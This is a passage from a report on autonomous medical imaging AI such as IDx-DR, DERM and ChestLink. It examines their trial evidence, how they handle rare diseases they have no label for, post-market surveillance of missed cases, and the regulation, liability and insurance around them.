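Corrections can also be wrong, so the proposal limits what the system may learn from them. The system would apply a correction to everyone's scans only after several readers had independently made the same kind of correction in a minimum number of cases. One reader's habit would affect only that reader's results, and the system would discard a correction made only once. If readers consistently disagreed about a kind of case, the system would send similar cases to a clinician. Zhu acknowledges that these rules would delay learning from a lone specialist. That specialist may be the only person who recognises a rare disease.

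The proposal is untested and does not cover diagnosis. Information that outlines often spill into bone would not help a system name a disease it has no label for. Clinicians can also correct only the scans they read. If they read only the scans the system refers to them, a system that confidently clears old, dark bleeds will never be corrected for it.

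## Medical systems that already decide without a clinician

Some products already clear patients without a clinician looking at their images. IDx-DR does this for diabetic eye damage in American doctors' offices, and DERM does it for suspected skin cancer in parts of the NHS. ChestLink has European approval to do it for chest X-rays. Breast screening programs have been more cautious, and in the largest trial a radiologist still read every mammogram.

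### Retinal screening

IDx-DR, which Digital Diagnostics now sells as LumineticsCore, decides whether an adult with diabetes needs to see an eye specialist. A staff member with about four hours' training takes two photographs of each eye, and the software returns an answer within seconds.

I.M. Matters' *First AI device approved to detect diabetic retinopathy* (2018) reports that doctors should not use the device on patients with blurred vision, floaters or persistent vision loss, or on those who have had eye surgery, laser treatment or injections in the eye. The trade publication Drug Discovery and Development adds that it should not be used on pregnant women, because their retinopathy can progress very rapidly. These eligibility rules exclude many of the patients most likely to have an unusual retina, but they work only if somebody asks about symptoms before taking the photographs.

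*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that led to the FDA's approval. It enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The manufacturer, then called IDx, paid for the trial and is listed among the authors' affiliations. To limit the company's influence, an outside firm locked the software before the trial and withheld the images and results from IDx until the data were final.

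The required endpoints were a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%, which was the performance the company expected when it planned the trial's size. The formal test was easier, because the company had to rule out a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 77.5%. After a statistical correction for the deliberate recruitment of higher-risk patients, the system achieved a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial shows that the true sensitivity is well above 75%, but not that it is above 85%.

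Few of the 25 cases the system missed were severe. It flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening damage, including all 16 with the most advanced form, in which fragile new blood vessels grow. Its sensitivity would be higher if cases were weighted by severity.

In the trial, an optical scan that measures retinal thickness found swelling at the centre of vision in 19 people. Expert readers could identify only six of them from photographs. IDx-DR flagged 16 of the 19, probably because most of them had other damage that was visible in the photographs.

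### When IDx-DR refuses to judge

Before looking for disease, IDx-DR checks whether the photographs show the right part of the retina and are sharp and well lit. If they fail, the operator tries again, up to three times. If those attempts also fail, the operator gives eye drops to widen the pupils and tries up to three more times. A patient who still has no result needs to see a specialist because, according to Innolitics' copy of the FDA summary, the cause may be sight-threatening retinopathy or another abnormality, such as a cataract.

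Most people in the trial needed only one set of photographs, and about 24% needed the drops. In the end, 33 of the 852 people with a reference diagnosis (4%) got no result. Ten of the 33 had the disease, a slightly higher share than among the others. If a missing result counts as a referral, the system referred 183 of the 208 people with the disease, a sensitivity of 88%. Its specificity falls to 86%, because the 23 people without the disease who got no result would have made an unnecessary trip.

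Later studies give very different results, partly because they used the system differently. *Reliable AI System for DR Screening* (Seminara) summarises a Mayo Clinic study in which staff used eye drops whenever the first photographs failed. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* compared the system with ophthalmologists in Poland and India. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) tested it at a German diabetes hospital without using eye drops or retaking photographs the software rejected.

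| Study | Patients | Got a result | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 852 | 96% | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| Mayo Clinic | 1,052 | 92% | 100% | 89.2% |
| Polish and Indian graders | 865 | 90% | 99.3% | About 69% |
| German hospital | 875 | 63% | 94.4% (severe disease only) | 90.5% (severe disease only) |

Two Dutch studies found lower sensitivities, 79.4% and 68%. Some of the spread is probably due to what each study checked the software against. At the Mayo Clinic, human readers checked it against photographs, so disease that the photographs did not show would not have counted as a miss. Mayo's perfect score is also based on only about 38 people with the disease, so the true miss rate could be as high as 8%. About 100 of the 138 people the system flagged there did not have the disease.

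The German study included children and people already diagnosed with retinopathy, and it used a second type of camera for some patients, so it is not a fair test of the American product. It is more useful as a test of abstention. Patients who got a result averaged 46 years old, compared with 61 for those whose photographs the software rejected and 64 for those whom staff could not photograph at all. Small pupils and cataracts were common reasons for failure. Staff could not obtain a full set of photographs for 37% of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye.

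The software therefore often refused to give a result to people who needed a specialist. Refusing is right if those people get an appointment soon, but the hospital had an ophthalmologist on site only once a week. A clinic that refers over a third of its patients because the software gave no result also loses much of the saving it expected.

The operator's skill matters too. A medical student who took some of the photographs had 46.9% of them rejected on the first day and none on the fourth. After a break of 196 days, 18.8% were rejected. Operators at a small practice that tests a few patients a month could also lose skill between tests.

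### Eye diseases IDx-DR does not look for

IDx-DR contains separate detectors for the typical signs of diabetic damage, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another program combines their outputs into one answer. This design makes the system less likely to rely on irrelevant features of the photograph, but none of its detectors is designed to find a mole or a tumour.

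Abràmoff and colleagues report what happened to people with signs of two common eye diseases outside the label.

| Sign in the photographs | People | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration | 26 | 13 | 13 |

The system flagged about half of these people, compared with 29% of everyone in the trial. Some may have also had diabetic damage, and others may have had something that resembled it. Either way, a patient with another eye disease cannot rely on being flagged incidentally. The system cleared six people with enlarged optic cups, and the researchers estimate that about two of them had glaucoma.

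They do not report any rarer eye disease, and the trial was too small to show much about one. If a condition affects one person in 10,000, the chance that any of the 819 people analysed had it was only 8%.

The FDA accepted this gap partly because patients should still see an eye specialist as usual. Drug Discovery and Development mentions complete examinations at ages 40 and 60, and whenever symptoms appear. This safeguard depends on patients keeping their appointments, but fewer than half of people with diabetes follow the recommended schedule of eye examinations, which is the main reason for having the product. The FDA also reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later test could catch what an earlier one missed, but that argument does not apply to a fast-growing tumour.

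For someone who would never have seen a specialist, though, the photograph does no harm and may save their sight. The danger is to people who would otherwise have had a full examination but skip it because the software found nothing. None of these studies measured how many people do that.

More than 1,000 clinics use the system, according to a manufacturer's figure cited in *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review. The review also notes that the manufacturer accepts contractual liability, an unusual arrangement that gives it a financial reason to avoid missed cases, at least of the disease the system is labeled to detect.

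### Skin cancer

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, examines close-up photographs of suspicious skin lesions in adults. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), NICE, which advises the NHS on which tests and treatments to adopt, describes how the service uses DERM. A family doctor refers the patient to the urgent skin cancer service, and trained staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens, which magnifies the skin and reduces glare. If DERM labels the lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent service with advice on what changes to watch for. If it gives any other label, a dermatologist reviews the case.

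DERM can label a lesion as one of three cancers (melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma), as one of three conditions that may be early cancers or precancerous, or as benign. It has no label for rare skin cancers, such as Merkel cell carcinoma, an aggressive tumour that often looks like a harmless lump.

DERM's method of choosing a label offers some protection against such cases. It reports the most dangerous label whose threshold the lesion crosses, even if a harmless one is more likely. A rare cancer can therefore be mislabelled and still be sent to a dermatologist, which is good enough for triage. The patient is in danger only if the tumour stays below the threshold for every label except "benign".

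The product's exclusions are also broad. Staff should not use it on lesions that are wider than about 15 mm, openly ulcerated, previously biopsied, or hidden by hair, tattoos or scars. It excludes the genitals, moist surfaces such as the inside of the mouth, the skin under the nails, and the palms and soles. In company data from NHS services, about 25% of the lesions in the urgent service were ineligible. Patients with ineligible lesions go straight to a dermatologist.

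Because of the rule on palms and soles, DERM never assesses most acral melanomas, the rare form that other software detected well in the study described earlier. The rule is cautious, but people with dark skin benefit less from any faster service because they are most likely to develop melanoma in these places.

### Nineteen rare cancers

The most detailed public evidence on DERM and rare cancers comes from hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas et al., 2023) analysed 8,571 lesions with confirmed outcomes. Skin Analytics paid for the study, and most of its authors worked for the company or held shares in it.

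The hospitals used two versions of the software. Version A gave a cancer label to 871 of 902 cancers (96.6%) and version B to 246 of 248 (99.2%). Version B labelled the other two as an early, non-invasive cancer, so a dermatologist still saw them.

The study counted 19 lesions as rare cancers. DERM labelled 16 of them as melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma and three as benign. Two of the three were melanoma deposits beneath the skin that did not change its surface, so the images did not show them. A review panel decided that these two lesions should never have gone to DERM. The third was a lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, which did cause visible changes.

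A sensitivity of 84% on cancers without a label is encouraging and suggests that the worst-label-first rule works, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 97%. The study lists several kinds of rare tumour, but not Merkel cell carcinoma. Version B, the newer of the two, was tested on only three rare cancers. It referred all three, which would not be surprising even if it typically missed half of such cases.

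### What the second readers changed

At both hospitals, a dermatologist working with Skin Analytics checked every patient whom DERM had marked for discharge. These dermatologists often disagreed with the software.

| Version and hospital | Marked for discharge | Overturned by second reader | Cancers among those overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Birmingham | 1,393 | 502 (36%) | 11 |
| A, West Suffolk | 168 | 81 (48%) | 1 |
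| B, Birmingham | 1,486 | 588 (40%) | 0 |
| B, West Suffolk | 297 | 146 (49%) | 0 |

With version A, the second readers found 12 cancers among 1,561 planned discharges, or one in 130. With version B, they sent 734 more patients to hospital dermatologists and found no cancer. Thomas and colleagues conclude that hospitals could safely drop the second read.

The researchers' case is fairly strong for common cancers. If none of the 1,783 patients that version B marked for discharge had cancer, the true rate of cancer among such patients is probably below one in 590. But most of these patients had no biopsy. The researchers assumed a lesion was harmless if a dermatologist thought so and the patient had not returned with cancer in it. Some patients had been followed for only a few months.

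The case is much weaker for rare cancers, because three examples are too few to show that a second read is unnecessary. The high rate of disagreement does not establish whether a second read is needed either. Dermatologists may have overturned so many discharges because they noticed something the software could not assess, or because referring a patient is easier than taking the blame for a missed cancer.

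### NICE's conditions

In May 2025, NICE allowed NHS services to use DERM for three years while the company collects more evidence. The product needs the relevant regulatory approvals, and services must monitor its accuracy. A healthcare professional must also review the result for anyone with black or brown skin, because the studies included very few such patients. For other patients, this review is one of several possible safeguards, so autonomous use is allowed. After the three years, NICE will decide whether to recommend routine use.

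The committee found no evidence that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists do. It also heard an estimate that a second read could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. A rough calculation from NICE's figures gives a cost of about £4,700 for each extra cancer found, if DERM marks half of patients for discharge. About 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer, so 1,000 patients would include 60 with cancer, and the second read would find about 1.8 more of them. Checking the 500 patients marked for discharge at £17 each would cost £8,500. The true cost would be higher, because second readers also send many healthy patients to hospital. That still seems reasonable if the extra cancers are melanomas, but less clearly so if they are slow-growing.

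In *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions*, a 2026 assessment for Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research, Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues estimate that using DERM autonomously would discharge about half of patients and send around 1% of all patients home with a malignant lesion. Most of these lesions would probably be slow-growing basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread. The assessors were independent, but they pooled accuracy data supplied by the company, and they warn that every study excluded a substantial share of patients. They also found strong resistance, especially among clinicians, to using DERM without a dermatologist.

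### The manufacturer's 2026 data

*Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence* reports a much larger set of results, from 116,419 lesions that DERM assessed between December 2023 and November 2025. A dermatologist gave every lesion a second read. McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, who wrote the paper, all work for Skin Analytics.

| Type of lesion | Number | Sensitivity | Missed by DERM (approximate) |
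|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 1,889 | 96.9% | 59 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 2,334 | 98.1% | 44 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 5,420 | 97.9% | 114 |
| Precancerous lesions | 2,651 | 94.6% | 143 |

These figures cover only the 90,236 lesions (77.5%) with a known outcome. The other 26,183 could make the results better or worse, depending on why their outcomes are missing. If most belonged to patients whom a dermatologist had confidently discharged, they probably include few cancers.

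DERM was far better at clearing obviously harmless lesions than doubtful ones. It labelled as benign 87.1% of the lesions that dermatologists judged harmless by eye, but only 23.7% of those that a biopsy showed to be harmless. A cautious system should behave this way, since it should flag lesions that worry a dermatologist enough to biopsy.

The results do not include rare cancers. Rare cancers made up about 1.7% of all cancers at the two hospitals in the earlier study. At that rate, the new data would contain roughly 160 of them, over eight times as many as the public evidence covers. If DERM had referred all 160, its true miss rate for rare cancers as a group would probably be below 2%. The company may already have the records needed to check this, and any hospital considering autonomous use should ask for them.

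On 6 October 2026, Skin Analytics announced that the NHS in South East England was introducing DERM across the region, which the company calls the largest deployment of autonomous medical AI in NHS history. A rollout of that size will include patients with even very rare skin cancers.

### Consumer skin apps

The skin-checking apps that anyone can download have a much worse record than DERM, though people sometimes confuse them with it. Thomas and colleagues cite an analysis of 43 apps whose average sensitivity for melanoma was only 28%. In a 2021 test, Steele and colleagues gave one consumer app photographs of two rare, aggressive cancers, Merkel cell carcinoma and melanoma without pigment, and it rated about a fifth of the photographs as low-risk.

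The app's errors show that software can give a reassuring result for a rare and deadly tumour, but they are not evidence about DERM, which is a different product used in different circumstances. An app user may take a poor photograph of any spot, and may not see a doctor if the result is reassuring. DERM's patients have already seen a doctor who suspected cancer, and trained staff take the photographs. Nobody has published a comparable test of DERM on Merkel cell carcinoma.

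### Chest X-rays

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European approval in 2022. It writes the final report for chest X-rays it classifies as free of abnormalities and leaves all others to a radiologist.

ChestLink is the software that caught nearly all the critical films in the 2023 Danish study mentioned earlier. It was so cautious that it cleared only about 8% of the films, so a radiologist would still have to read the other 92%. The study, with around 1,500 films, was also too small to show how ChestLink handles any particular rare disease.

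Storey and colleagues ran a silent trial in Britain of a product from another company, Annalise. It classified about 20% of the X-rays as normal, so it would have saved more work than ChestLink did in Denmark, but it missed a clinically significant finding in one of every 400 X-rays it classified as normal.

At the same rates, a service that took a million chest X-rays a year would clear about 197,000 of them without a radiologist, and the software would have missed a significant finding in about 490 of those. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious those findings were and how many of them radiologists would also have missed. In Plesner's 2024 study, the software's misses were more often critical than those in radiologists' reports, which is some reason for concern.

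British law does not yet allow autonomous reporting, but a hospital could still use such software to sort X-rays by urgency. A radiologist would eventually read the ones the software classified as normal, though possibly with less care after seeing that result.

### Breast screening

A screening method can detect more cancers without being better, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The number of interval cancers, which appear between a clear mammogram and the next screening, is more informative. Some of these are tumours that the readers missed, and others grew quickly after the mammogram. If AI caused radiologists to miss dangerous tumours, interval cancers should become more common.

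The Swedish MASAI trial, in which AI replaced one of the two readers for low-risk mammograms, reported its interval cancer results in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (82 cancers) and 1.76 with standard double reading (93 cancers). The difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. This range was narrow enough to show that AI was not worse by more than the margin set in advance. There were also fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types with AI (43 compared with 59). Funding came from Swedish public bodies and a cancer charity, not from the software's manufacturer.

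This is the best evidence for any of the four uses, because the trial randomly assigned women to the two methods and followed them for two years. But it does not show that AI can clear women without a radiologist, since one radiologist still read each low-risk mammogram. It also provides little evidence about rare tumours, because a type that accounts for 1% of interval cancers would have appeared about once in each group.

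The Spanish trial described earlier, in which AI alone judged the low-risk mammograms, came closer to autonomous use. But every woman also had standard double reading, so the trial cannot show how many interval cancers there would have been if the AI's decision had been final. Testing that directly would mean sending some women home based only on the AI's reading, and a screening programme would need strong evidence before agreeing to that.

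### A disease without a label

The systems differ most in what happens to a patient whose disease is not on their list.

| System | Clears a patient when | Response to a disease without a label | Next chance to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | It finds too few signs of diabetic damage | Refers the patient only if the disease resembles diabetic damage or spoils the photograph | A full eye examination |
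| DERM | Every lesion falls below the threshold for all the dangerous labels | Refers the patient if the lesion looks enough like a labelled cancer or precancer | A second read, if there is one, or the patient's return |
| ChestLink | It is highly confident that the film is normal | Leaves the film to a radiologist if the disease makes it look abnormal | Another X-ray, or the doctor who ordered the first |
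| AI in the MASAI trial | It never does so alone | May give the mammogram a low risk score | The radiologist who reads it |

IDx-DR offers the least protection. It checks for signs of only one disease, so a retinal tumour without diabetic damage is not grounds for referral. DERM and ChestLink check for anything that should prevent them from clearing a patient, so an unusual image is more likely to reach a clinician. The only direct evidence of this is that DERM referred 16 of 19 cases, and the lymphoma shows that this approach can fail.

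Patients' circumstances partly offset these differences or make them worse. Someone with a suspicious mole can see it growing and has already persuaded one doctor to take it seriously. Someone who has a chest X-ray usually has a cough or pain and will return if it persists. IDx-DR is meant for people without symptoms, and a tumour at the edge of the retina may cause none until it is large. The patients the software protects least are therefore also the least likely to return on their own, so a clinic that uses IDx-DR should book their full eye examinations even after a negative result.

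## Finding and handling failures after release

Tests before release include few cases of each rare kind, so some failures will appear only once a system is in use. Hospitals and manufacturers look for these failures through post-market surveillance, which means collecting and reviewing data on a device's performance and harms after release. This surveillance is more important because few AI devices have had trials that measured patient outcomes.

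### Why misses stay hidden

A false alarm usually comes to light within weeks, when a clinician examines the patient and finds nothing wrong, but a miss can stay hidden much longer because the patient goes home and nobody looks at the image again. Clinicians can't check every patient to find the misses. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, the study of DERM at two NHS hospitals, notes that it would be unethical to biopsy every skin lesion, including those very unlikely to be cancer.

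The correct diagnosis may arrive months or years later, perhaps at another hospital that doesn't know software cleared an earlier image. Even at the same hospital, the pathologist who identifies the tumour has no routine reason to look up the software's answer. Anyone who does also needs to know which version produced it. According to *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, British radiation rules require hospitals to keep an inventory of the software that helps them interpret X-rays and CT scans, including its current version. Storing the version with every result would be safer.

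Skin Analytics searches for DERM patients who return. None of the patients discharged after an assessment by version A or B had come back to the same service with cancer in the same lesion. But the follow-up was short, and the search would not have found anyone who went elsewhere. The study also counted a returning cancer as a miss only if the patient came back within six months. Before these versions, four lesions at the Birmingham hospital were found to be cancer on a second visit, and only one of those visits was within six months of the first. DERM had not cleared the four lesions, but they show that a patient with a missed cancer can take more than six months to return.

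### Ways of finding misses

| Method | Failures it can catch | Failures it tends to overlook | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reads of a random sample of cleared cases | Common misses that a clinician can see | Rare misses | Days |
| Linkage to cancer registries and pathology records | Missed cancers, even if another hospital diagnoses them | Diseases that no registry or biopsy records | Months or years |
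| A second algorithm run over past cases | Visible findings that the first reader overlooked | Blind spots that both readers share | Hours or days |
| Monitors of inputs and outputs | Changes that affect many images | Faults confined to a rare kind of case | Days or weeks |
| Incident reports | Striking single misses, including unexpected kinds | Misses that nobody connects with the software | Unpredictable |

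Rereading a random sample of cleared scans gives an unbiased estimate of the overall miss rate, but the sample will seldom include a rare kind of miss. If a clinician rereads 5% of cleared scans and the system misses three cases of one rare kind a year, the sample will include one of those cases about every seven years on average.

Thomas and colleagues' DERM study suggests giving every case the software clears a second read at first. The manufacturer could stop once the software had met its sensitivity targets for at least six months at two or more sites. That is reasonable for common cancers, but it would test the software on too few rare ones. The two hospitals in the study found 19 rare cancers in about 15 months, so six months would bring in only about eight. Even if the software caught all eight, its true miss rate for rare cancers could be as high as 31%.

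Registry linkage can find the most serious misses. A hospital sends the registry a list of the people its software cleared, and the registry identifies those who were later diagnosed with cancer. Breast screening programmes count interval cancers in much the same way. Radiologists then have to judge whether the cancer was visible in the original image. Knowing the diagnosis makes it easier to believe that it was, so they should reread the image mixed in with others, without knowing which patients became ill. When DERM misses a cancer, three dermatologists and an AI expert review the case. They consider whether the cancer was probably present at the first visit, and whether the miss was caused by a lesion that should have been excluded, an unusual presentation or the software itself.

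A second algorithm works faster. In *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs*, a post for the European Society of Radiology, the radiologist Laurens Topff describes a test on 25,104 chest X-rays from two institutions. After a radiologist had signed each report, one program looked for abnormalities in the image, another extracted the findings from the report, and the system listed the discrepancies. The radiologists had overlooked something clinically relevant in 0.1% of the X-rays, or about 25. However, the system listed many discrepancies, and another radiologist had to review them to find those that mattered.

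The same comparison can reveal the software's misses. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an audit that searches radiology reports for pneumothorax and checks whether the AI flagged the same films. This audit can't find a pneumothorax that both the radiologist and the AI missed. The college's simpler audit starts from the films the AI flagged, so it shows how many flags were correct but can't reveal the AI's misses. In autonomous use, cleared images have no signed report, so a hospital would need a second product to check them, preferably from a developer that used different training data.

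Monitors track measures such as image brightness, the share of images flagged and how often clinicians disagree with the software. In one case the college describes, a breast screening site upgraded its mammography machines' software, and the share of women the AI flagged for recall tripled to nearly 50%. Staff noticed, and a new threshold corrected it. The college also suggests a review if the rate of disagreement about pneumothorax rises from 3% to 8% over two audits. But a fault that causes two extra misses a year among 100,000 scans changes the share of flagged images by only 0.002 percentage points, which is far too little for a monitor to detect.

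Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to look for. Hospitals should report near misses too because, as Liu and colleagues explain, another hospital using the same software may lack the safeguard that prevented harm. But the number of reports is a poor measure of the miss rate, because nobody knows how many missed cases went unreported.

### How long a worsening can go unnoticed

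Suppose one kind of rare case occurs about five times a year at a hospital, and a software update raises the system's miss rate on it from 20% to 60%. The expected number of misses rises from one a year to three. If misses occur independently, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k misses) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Here λ is the expected number of misses a year. An alarm that sounds at four misses in a year has a 2% chance of sounding falsely each year if λ is still 1, and a 35% chance of catching a rise to 3. After such a rise, the hospital would wait almost three years on average for the alarm. Lowering the threshold to three misses would increase the yearly chance of catching the change to 58%, but it would also increase the chance of a false alarm to 8%.

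Twenty similar hospitals that pool their counts would expect 20 misses a year before the update and 60 after it.

| Arrangement | Expected misses before and after | Alarm set at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital, one year | 1 and 3 | 4 | 2% | 35% |
| One hospital, one year, half of misses discovered | 0.5 and 1.5 | 3 | 1% | 19% |
| Twenty hospitals, one year | 20 and 60 | 30 | 2% | Over 99.9% |
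| Twenty hospitals, three months | 5 and 15 | 11 | 1% | 88% |

Monitoring more kinds of case also produces more false alarms. If a hospital monitored 200 rare kinds of case this way, each with one expected miss a year and an alarm set at four misses, it would get about four false alarms a year.

Pooling works when the fault affects every site, as a bad software update would. If only one of the twenty hospitals has the problem, perhaps because of a new scanner, the expected total rises from 20 to 22, and the alarm, set at 30, has only a 6% chance of sounding. So each hospital still needs its own monitors.

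The hospitals must also use the same definitions for each rare kind of case. A manufacturer can combine results from all its customers, but it depends on hospitals to send the final diagnoses. The Royal College of Radiologists keeps a registry of which NHS organisations use which products, so that they can share their experiences with them. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* describes how British regulators piloted FAMOS, a continuous monitoring tool from the company Newton's Tree.

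### The medical algorithmic audit

Once a few misses have turned up, someone has to work out whether they share a cause. Liu and colleagues' medical algorithmic audit is a procedure for this, which a developer or a hospital can use before or after release. It has five stages:

1. Scoping: state what the system is for, what benefit it should bring and which errors are so severe that they should never happen.
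2. Mapping: trace each step from the patient's arrival to the clinical decision, list what could go wrong and rank the risks.
3. Collecting evidence: gather the test data, earlier evaluations and descriptions of the model and its training data.
4. Testing: look for patterns in the errors, compare subgroups and try inputs designed to make the system fail.
5. Reflection: decide whether the risk is acceptable, choose a remedy and plan the next audit.

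A hospital can do most of this without the model's code by submitting its own images and examining the answers, if the developer allows it.

The ranking can include a score for how likely existing safeguards are to detect a failure before it does harm. In the audit of the Adelaide hip fracture detector, the researchers left this score out because the hospital's normal workflow could not easily detect most of the failures. They recommended monitoring misshapen hips further. If more cases confirmed the problem, the developer could exclude such hips from the detector's intended use.

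Liu and colleagues also suggest "hard stop" thresholds, which are minimum levels of performance agreed in advance. If the system falls below one, the hospital immediately stops using it. For a rare kind of case, a single hospital could wait years for enough misses to show that performance had fallen below a threshold. It could instead agree that one miss of an especially dangerous kind will trigger a full review.

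Few clinicians are trained to carry out the audit, and it covers only errors that someone has already found or can trigger.

### Responding to a failure

A hospital that finds a serious fault should first contain it, by having clinicians read the affected kind of scan or by switching the software off. Switching it off can do harm if clinicians suddenly have thousands of extra images to read, so Liu and colleagues advise weighing that risk against the risk of leaving it on.

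The hospital then needs to review past cases from the period when the fault was present. If the fault affects head scans taken after brain surgery, the hospital can use surgical records to find those scans. At the rate in the study described earlier, they would make up about 8,500 of every 100,000 scans. If the software misses old, dark bleeds, no record distinguishes the affected scans from normal ones, so the hospital may have to run another algorithm on every scan the software cleared. The hospital should contact each patient as soon as a reread suggests that the software missed something dangerous.

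Narrowing a tool's intended use can prevent a failure from recurring. The Royal College of Radiologists gives a hypothetical example in which software that moves urgent head scans up the reading list is not authorised for children, so a child's scan showing a bleed goes unread for hours. The department then keeps the software for adults and moves every child's head scan to the top of the list. However, Liu and colleagues warn that exclusions may create a two-tier service in which excluded patients get worse care.

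Retraining may fix the fault but can also introduce new ones. In another of the college's cases, after an update, software that measures lung nodules found a different number of them in 80% of the scans checked. For about 20% of patients, the measured size changed enough to alter their follow-up. A developer should therefore retest the new version on every kind of case the old one handled well, and run it silently before it affects care again.

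Some faults lead to a recall, which in the United States can mean correcting a product where it is. For software, a recall often consists of a warning or an update. For example, iRhythm's wearable heart monitor, Zio AT, stopped transmitting abnormal heart rhythms after it had sent a set number of recordings. Patients with the most frequent rhythm problems were the most likely to reach the limit. iRhythm warned customers in 2022, and the FDA sent the company a warning letter in 2023. The cause was a transmission limit rather than a neural network's mistake, but the result was similar in that the product worked for most patients and failed some of those at greatest risk.

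### Rules on surveillance and updates

| | Reporting harm | Updates planned in advance |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions. Hospitals have 10 working days to report deaths and serious injuries. | The FDA can authorise a plan for future changes along with the device. |
| European Union | Manufacturers have up to 15 days to report serious incidents, or 10 if someone has died. They must also report significant rises in less serious ones. | Under the AI Act, changes that the manufacturer planned and an assessor reviewed at the outset need no new assessment. |
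| Great Britain | Regulations in force since June 2025 set similar deadlines and require surveillance in proportion to the device's risk. | The regulator is still testing how such plans should work. |

The European Commission proposed simplifying the EU's device rules in December 2025, so manufacturers should check the current deadlines. Deadlines also don't help find misses that nobody has noticed. Thomas and colleagues noted in 2023 that British and American regulators required surveillance without specifying what data to collect, how often or how to analyse it. In September 2025, the FDA was still asking for advice on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The FDA also asked about monitoring after release in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices.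 In reply, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that such controls should increase gradually with risk rather than jump abruptly between categories.

In the United States, a manufacturer can use a predetermined change control plan to describe the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test them, and what risks they carry. It can then release any update that follows the plan without a new application, provided the intended use stays the same. A plan could, for example, allow regular retraining on newly collected rare cases. But an update can improve average performance while making the system worse at recognising one rare disease, so the plan should set a minimum result for each important kind of case as well as overall.

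Britain is testing such plans through the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators work through difficult rules together. The *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* lists update plans and surveillance among three areas that an earlier pilot had found critical and unresolved. The programme accepted seven of the 51 applications for its second phase.

### Who answers for a miss

If software clears a patient who later dies of the disease it missed, the family could blame the developer, the hospital or the doctor who ordered the test. Throughout the autumn of 2026, American doctors and developers argued about who should be liable. In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026), organisations of healthcare providers urge the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of their generative AI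 devices because, they argue, the companies are best placed to evaluate them. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that doctors also want legal protection from AI's mistakes.

The FDA's discussion paper would already leave much of the burden with manufacturers. A company that builds a device on someone else's AI model would still have to show that the device is safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). But this duty to the regulator doesn't settle who pays an injured patient. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice. The paper also concerns generative devices, which few hospitals use to clear patients.

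The providers' argument is even stronger for narrow systems that work alone. A doctor who never sees the image can't correct the answer, while the manufacturer can compare results across hospitals and fix the fault everywhere. The maker of IDx-DR already accepts contractual liability. But hospitals control some things that manufacturers do not, such as which patients staff test and when they upgrade a scanner. After the mammography upgrade described above, it would have been hard to hold the AI's developer solely responsible if nobody at the site had checked the results. A sensible contract would make the manufacturer liable for errors within the intended use, and the hospital liable for using the product for anything else or ignoring warnings.

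The EU has moved towards making manufacturers liable. Its new product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. Courts may presume a product was defective if its technical complexity makes this excessively difficult for an injured person to prove.

Liability is of little use to a patient if nobody can pay, and some insurers are withdrawing cover for AI. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers were preparing to exclude AI risks. By November, such exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most customers had not checked theirs, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Other policies don't mention AI at all, which could lead to disputes over claims,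 according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). Healthcare companies face the same problem, and are adopting AI faster than insurance policies have adapted, according to *Digital health AI adoption is outpacing the policies covering it* (Rosanes, 2026).

An insurance exclusion limited to generative AI would probably not affect a narrow system that reads retinal photographs, but one that applies to any claim "arising out of" AI might. The broader exclusion could apply even when a doctor made the final decision after seeing the software's answer. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over the new exclusions. Before a hospital lets software clear patients on its own, it should get written confirmation from its own insurer and the manufacturer's insurer that they will cover a missed diagnosis.

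## Rare situations in driving and storm forecasting

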